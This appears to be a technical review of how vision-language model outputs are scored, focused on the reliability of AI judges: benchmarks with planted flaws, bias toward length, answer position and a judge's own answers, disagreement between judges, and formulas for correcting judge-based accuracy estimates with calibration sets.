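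VL-Guide-S agreed with human ratings better than earlier scorers that rate several criteria, and it ran much faster. However, the navigation ratings in this test came from 25 sighted annotators, and GPT-4o mini supplied the ratings for the final stage of training. The results show that a model can learn to apply criteria that blind people helped shape, but they are weaker evidence that blind people would agree with its scores.

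The annotators' overall ratings also correlated much more strongly with sufficiency (0.85) than with the absence of hallucinations (0.35). The scales probably explain part of the difference, because hallucination was rated yes or no and the others from 1 to 5. Still, a developer who used only the overall rating might favour a full set of directions with an invented step.

Li, Liang and colleagues, in *PAVE* (2026), avoid this by putting correctness first. They train VLMs to answer questions that blind people asked while filming their surroundings. An automatic evaluator marks each answer right or wrong (*C* = 1 or 0) and rates its quality (*S*) from 0 to 5 on nearly the same criteria as VL-Guide-S. The training reward is:

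reward = 2*C* + *S*/5

A wrong answer gets at most 1 and a right one at least 2, so a well-written wrong answer can't outscore a right one. Among right answers, the score depends on quality. "Pull the door handle" is correct but gets only 3 for quality, while an answer that adds that the handle is on the user's right and opens towards them gets 5.

Scoring answers only on correctness can reward ones that are unhelpful to blind users. Some untrained models got credit on questions about using appliances and other objects because they listed several possible actions, such as pressing a button and pulling a handle, one of which was right. A blind user would have to try the actions one by one, whereas a sighted user could see which was right.

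Compared with ordinary training on the same data, the full method raised InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy from 62.9% to 67.0% and its quality score from 3.07 to 3.29, with answers 38% shorter. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers became 51% shorter, but its quality score stayed at about 2.85, so shortening answers didn't by itself make them more useful by the evaluator's standard. The scores come from the automatic evaluator, so they don't show whether blind users would notice either change.

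## Can an AI judge be trusted to score these outputs?

Most of the newer scores, from HarmonicEval's ratings to PAVE's rewards, come from a judge model. Current judges can usually rank models that differ clearly in quality, but they are much less reliable on single answers. Their error rates also vary with the language of the answer and the model that wrote it. Evaluators can use a sample of human verdicts to measure those errors and correct an average score.

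### Planted flaws

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested whether judges notice errors that people put there on purpose. They built their benchmark, FOCUS, in three steps:

1. They took 600 images with prompts from seven existing benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an answer to each, and people checked the answers.
2. Gemini then rewrote the answers, planting one specified kind of flaw each time.
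3. People compared the two versions. They kept 1,253 rewrites with a subtle but real flaw, and set aside another 473 whose changes were harmless, such as paraphrases.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Visible details | A dalmatian becomes a labrador | 500 |
| Reasoning | An increase of 15% becomes 12% | 388 |
| Conflict between a long text and the image | A bright moon in a daytime scene | 187 |
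| Meaning and context | Diwali lamps become candles | 178 |

Four VLMs judged the original and flawed answers in three ways. When a judge scored each version separately, it missed the flaw if it gave both the same score. When it compared the two versions, it missed the flaw if it didn't choose the original. When it scored the flawed version with the original as a reference, it missed the flaw if it gave full marks. The table shows the percentage of flaws missed.

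| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, plain prompt | 32.3 | 44.1 | 41.6 | 40.6 |
| One answer, a score for each quality | 27.8 | 28.2 | 24.6 | 33.3 |
| Two answers, plain prompt | 13.1 | 15.7 | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| Two answers, a verdict for each quality | 11.6 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 13.7 |
| One answer with a reference | 15.1 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 21.8 |

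AI judges did best when they compared pairs of answers. Wrong visible details and wrong meaning or context were the hardest flaws to detect in a single answer, and judges missed both less often when comparing two. Gemini had the lowest miss rates in the pairwise tests, perhaps partly because it had written the original answers.

The results for single answers look worse once the harmless edits are considered, because the judges often changed their scores after those too. With the plain prompt, Gemini changed its score after 68% of the real flaws and 57% of the harmless edits. When GPT-5.4 scored each quality with a detailed rubric, it changed scores after 73.6% of the real flaws and 74.2% of the harmless edits. Asking for several scores probably reduced the misses partly by chance, because a flaw counted as missed only if every relevant score stayed the same, and more scores give more chances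 for one to change. The published rates combine rises and falls, so the judges may still have lowered their scores more often for real flaws than for harmless edits.

With the plain prompt, all four pairwise judges picked a winner in more than 80% of the pairs whose two versions were equally good. A pairwise win therefore doesn't show that the difference matters to a reader.

Longer reasoning reduced missed errors when judges scored one answer at a time, but it generally made pairwise judgments worse. Gemini also sometimes described an error in its written justification but left the score unchanged.

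### Three GPT judges on the same descriptions

The choice of judge can matter more than the quality of the text. In *Understanding AI Evaluation Patterns* (Abdoli, Cilibrasi and Al-Shikh, 2025), three GPT models scored 762 image descriptions written by Nvidia's Describe Anything Model. The judges compared each description with human-written text and did not see the image. The overall score was 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × completeness − a hallucination penalty, with negative results set to 0. The table gives the average scores in percent, with standard deviations.

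| Score | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.0 ± 0.2 | 81.8 ± 6.3 | 61.1 ± 15.3 |
| Completeness | 70.0 ± 0.4 | 70.0 ± 5.5 | 64.5 ± 15.4 |
| Hallucination penalty | 15.0 ± 0.2 | 18.6 ± 6.4 | 54.1 ± 18.8 |
| Overall | 64.0 ± 0.4 | 58.6 ± 11.4 | 17.8 ± 20.0 |

GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly depended on the text, so they are little use for ranking descriptions, although Abdoli and colleagues praise the model for its consistency. It gave nearly every description 0.85 for accuracy, 0.70 for completeness and a penalty of 0.15, for an overall score of 0.64. It gave exactly these scores to a description of two footprints in a desert with a stone between them, even though the description placed the scene on a beach, called the stone driftwood and arranged the footprints in a circle. GPT-5 gave the same description 0 overall.

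GPT-5's harshness isn't necessarily an error either. The prompt counted details missing from the human description as hallucinations, so a strict judge would also penalize true details. Abdoli and colleagues collected no human ratings of the descriptions, so their study can't show which judge was closest to the truth.

The judges agreed much better on specific questions. When all three used the same questions about each description, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o-mini gave an average score of 72.8%, GPT-4o 69.5% and GPT-5 64.8%. The gap between the most lenient and the strictest judge was 8 points, compared with 46 points for the overall scores in the table.

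### CUS-QA: overlap scores against a judge

*CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) tested metrics on questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine. Native speakers used Wikipedia pages to write some questions about text and others about photographs (for example, "Which Slovak cave is in the picture?"). Five models answered each type of question, in the local language and in English. Two people marked each answer as correct or incorrect.

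One judge was Llama 3.3 70B, a text-only model that received the question, the reference and the answer. Another was M-Prometheus, a model trained to judge in several languages. The researchers also tested chrF, which compares runs of characters, and BLEURT, a small model trained to rate how similar two texts are. The table shows each score's correlation with the human verdicts on single answers.

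| Score | Text questions | Questions about photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| BLEURT | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| chrF | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| M-Prometheus | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Overlap scores did fairly well on text questions because many of the answers are names, which leave little room for rewording. They also ranked whole models well on these questions, where chrF had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the human ranking. On photographs, chrF's correlation fell to 0.55 and BERTScore's was −0.27, although each ranking contained only five models.

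The drop in correlation on single answers overstates how much worse the metrics do on photographs. People accepted about 33% of the answers to text questions but only about 12% of those about photographs. A metric's correlation with a right-or-wrong label falls when one label is rare, even if the metric separates right from wrong answers equally well. By a rough calculation, this accounts for all of the drop for ROUGE-L and BLEURT and about three quarters of it for chrF. The judge's correlation did not drop, although accepted answers were just as rare for it.

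Llama's errors were as follows, in percent of all answers. The figures for photographs are averages of the six combinations of country and language.

| Human verdict | Llama accepts | Llama rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Text questions** | | |
| Correct | 29 | 4 |
| Incorrect | 5 | 61 |
| **Questions about photographs** | | |
| Correct | 10 | 2 |
| Incorrect | 2 | 86 |

The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out overall, so the judge's average score was close to the human one, but they did not balance within each language. On text questions, wrongly accepted answers made up 2% to 3% of the total in the local languages and 7% to 9% in English. When Llama 3.3 70B itself answered the questions about Czechia, people accepted 58.7% of its Czech answers and 52.5% of its English ones. The judge accepted 57.4% and 56.0%, which reduced the gap between the languages from 6.2 percentage points to 1.4.

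Some of these errors may come from the human labels. An answer counted as correct only if both annotators accepted it, so the judge was marked wrong whenever it accepted an answer that only one of them had accepted.

The judge also tended to fail on the same questions regardless of which model had answered, including ones about the singer Karel Gott and the football club Baník Ostrava. Libovický and colleagues found no pattern that explained which questions caused these failures.

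### Length, position, style and family

Researchers have documented several biases in AI judges of text, including preferences for longer answers, answers in a certain position and the judge's own writing. The evidence from tasks with images is less direct.

A judge that is biased toward longer captions can still agree with people, because people often prefer longer captions too. In CapArena, always choosing the longer caption matched individual human choices almost as often as GPT-4o did, so high agreement doesn't show that a judge ignores length.

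To control for position bias, Khan and colleagues ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. A judge that always picked the first answer would then miss half of the flaws, whereas in a single run it could miss none or all of them. Swapping keeps a preference for one position from deciding the overall result, but it doesn't improve the individual verdicts.

Cai and colleagues give the clearest evidence from visual tasks that style can affect an AI judge's scores. They found that a plausible explanation makes judges more likely to accept a wrong answer.

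Hirano and colleagues built Pearl without a large language model partly because they doubted that such models are neutral judges. They cite earlier studies for this bias and did not measure it themselves.

CUS-QA had Llama 3.3 70B judge its own answers along with those of four other models. The error counts on text questions imply that it accepted about 12% of its own wrong answers and about 7% of the others'. Self-preference could explain the difference, but Llama 3.3 70B was also the strongest of the five models, so its wrong answers may have been closer to right. A judge is also likely to accept wrong answers based on false beliefs it holds itself. On questions about photographs, where it judged none of its own answers, it accepted 3.6% of the wrong answers from Llama 4 Scout, a newer model from the same family, and 3.4% of those from idefics, an unrelated model.

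Pearl avoids this problem, but it was trained on human ratings, so it may reproduce the raters' biases, as VELA apparently did with fluency.

### Correcting an average score

For a judge that accepts or rejects answers, sensitivity is the share of right answers it accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. The judge accepts 57 of the 60 right answers and 8 of the 40 wrong ones, so the model appears to score 65%.

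Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse this calculation with a formula from 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. Llabrés and colleagues cite this paper as one reason for not using judge models in DocVQA2026.

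The direction of the error depends on how good the tested model is:

| True rate | Rate this judge reports |
|---|---|
| 20% | 35% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 91% |

The judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones, which shrinks the differences between their scores. A true gap of 10 points appears as 7.5. If the judge makes the same errors on every model, the ranking is still correct.

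Developers have to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have marked. This adds uncertainty to the corrected score. If the judge marks 1,000 answers, and both people and the judge mark a separate random sample of 200, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval of roughly 60% ± 7 points. Treating the judge's verdicts as true would suggest ± 3 points.

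The 200 human verdicts alone would also give an uncertainty of about ± 7 points, so the judge's 1,000 extra verdicts add almost nothing in this example. Lee and colleagues find that a corrected judge beats human labels alone only for some combinations of sensitivity, specificity and true accuracy.

A method called PPI++ gives a narrower interval from the same data, about ± 5 points in the example. It takes the average human verdict on the calibration set and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on the test set and the calibration set.

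### Reusing a calibration set

The medical formula is more attractive if developers can label 200 answers once and reuse them for every model they test. Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays valid on new data if the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. The English and local-language results in CUS-QA cast doubt on that assumption.

Suppose model A is right 60% of the time, as before, and model B only 55%, but B's wrong answers sound more convincing. The judge's specificity is 0.80 for A and 0.60 for B, so it accepts 65% of A's answers and about 70% of B's, and the worse model leads by 5 points. If the developer corrects both scores with A's calibration set, A gets 60% and B gets 67%, which widens the false lead to 7 points.

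*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of text-only exam questions. In biology, reusing one calibration set gave a confident estimate that the better model was the worse one.

The warning sign was the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. These were the values for each judge and tested model:

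| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the other numbers by about eleven. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and reusing a calibration set only if J is large enough and similar across the models. That check needs labelled answers from every model, so reusing the set saves less labelling. PPI++ also needs labels for each model, but it performed much better in Fiedler's simulations.

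CUS-QA's error counts imply a J of about 0.8 for Llama on both kinds of question. On text questions, J was about 0.88 in the local languages and 0.70 in English.

### The human yardstick

Human verdicts contain errors too, which limits how well any metric can agree with them. In the data behind LAVE, Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among two or more raters, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That figure describes individual judges, and averaging several judges' verdicts cancels some of the noise. With five judges per answer, the usual formulas give a maximum correlation of about 0.94 for a perfect metric. The true limit is a little lower because Mañas and colleagues reduced the five votes to three levels. LAVE's best result was 0.69, so human disagreement explains only a small part of its errors.

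Human raters agree less on some criteria than on others, which limits how closely a judge can match their ratings. In CUS-QA, Cohen's kappa between the two annotators averaged 0.86 for truthfulness, 0.84 for correctness and 0.80 for coherence, but 0.70 for relevance (whether the answer contained only what the question asked for). On Czech photographs, it was only about 0.6 for correctness and 0.5 for relevance. VELA's raters agreed poorly on fluency. For such criteria, a low correlation between the judge and the human ratings may be due to inconsistent ratings as much as to a poor judge. Collecting more ratings per text would help to distinguish these causes.

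A high correlation with human scores can also be misleading. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that marks every answer about 0.3 too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with people could be 0.95 while its kappa is only 0.45. The study compared 54 language models with three human annotators on 1,994 answers, some of them to questions about PDFs. Each model received the reference answer. Thirty-six models had a correlation of at least 0.80, and 27 of those also agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, or better.

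The best judge's average kappa with the annotators was 0.81, slightly above the 0.80 among the annotators themselves. This doesn't mean the judge was more accurate than a careful person, because a judge that usually matches the majority will agree with each annotator more often than two annotators who make separate mistakes agree with each other. Newer models weren't always better judges. Llama 3 70B, from 2024, had the highest correlation (0.88), while GPT-5's chat version ranked 33rd (0.81).

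### Which remedies help

Keeping the judge model fixed, as Zhang does in MMLongBench-Doc-V2, makes scores comparable over time but does not correct the judge's errors. For example, a fixed GPT-4o-mini judge would reproduce its near-constant score of 0.64.

Giving the judge a reference in the prompt helps most when a question has one right answer, as in CUS-QA. It made almost no difference in CapArena, where many different captions can be good. Judges can also rely too much on the reference's wording. When Khan and colleagues replaced their references with newly generated paraphrases, Gemini's miss rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8% and Qwen's from 21.8% to 23.1%.

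Asking a judge about one quality at a time helps when the developer wants to know about that quality. HarmonicEval's separate prompts were much better for judging conciseness but no better for correctness. FOCUS suggests a drawback, since judges that gave separate scores also reacted more often to harmless edits.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Abdoli and colleagues recommend judges from different model families, because the three GPT models wrote similar questions about the same images and Gemini's differed more. This shows that the families look for different things, but it doesn't show that their errors cancel out. The judges' scores also need to be on a common scale before they are averaged. A plain average of the three GPT scores in that study would be 47%, far from any of the three scores, and GPT-4o-mini's score would add no information to it. Asking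 one judge repeatedly is unlikely to fix the kind of error Llama made about Karel Gott.

Only human labels show how large the remaining errors are. A developer comparing two models would do best to label a random sample of answers from both, check the judge's J on each sample, and give the judge less weight if J is low. A calibration set doesn't help with judging a single answer, such as a medicine dose read from a photograph, because the correction applies only to averages.
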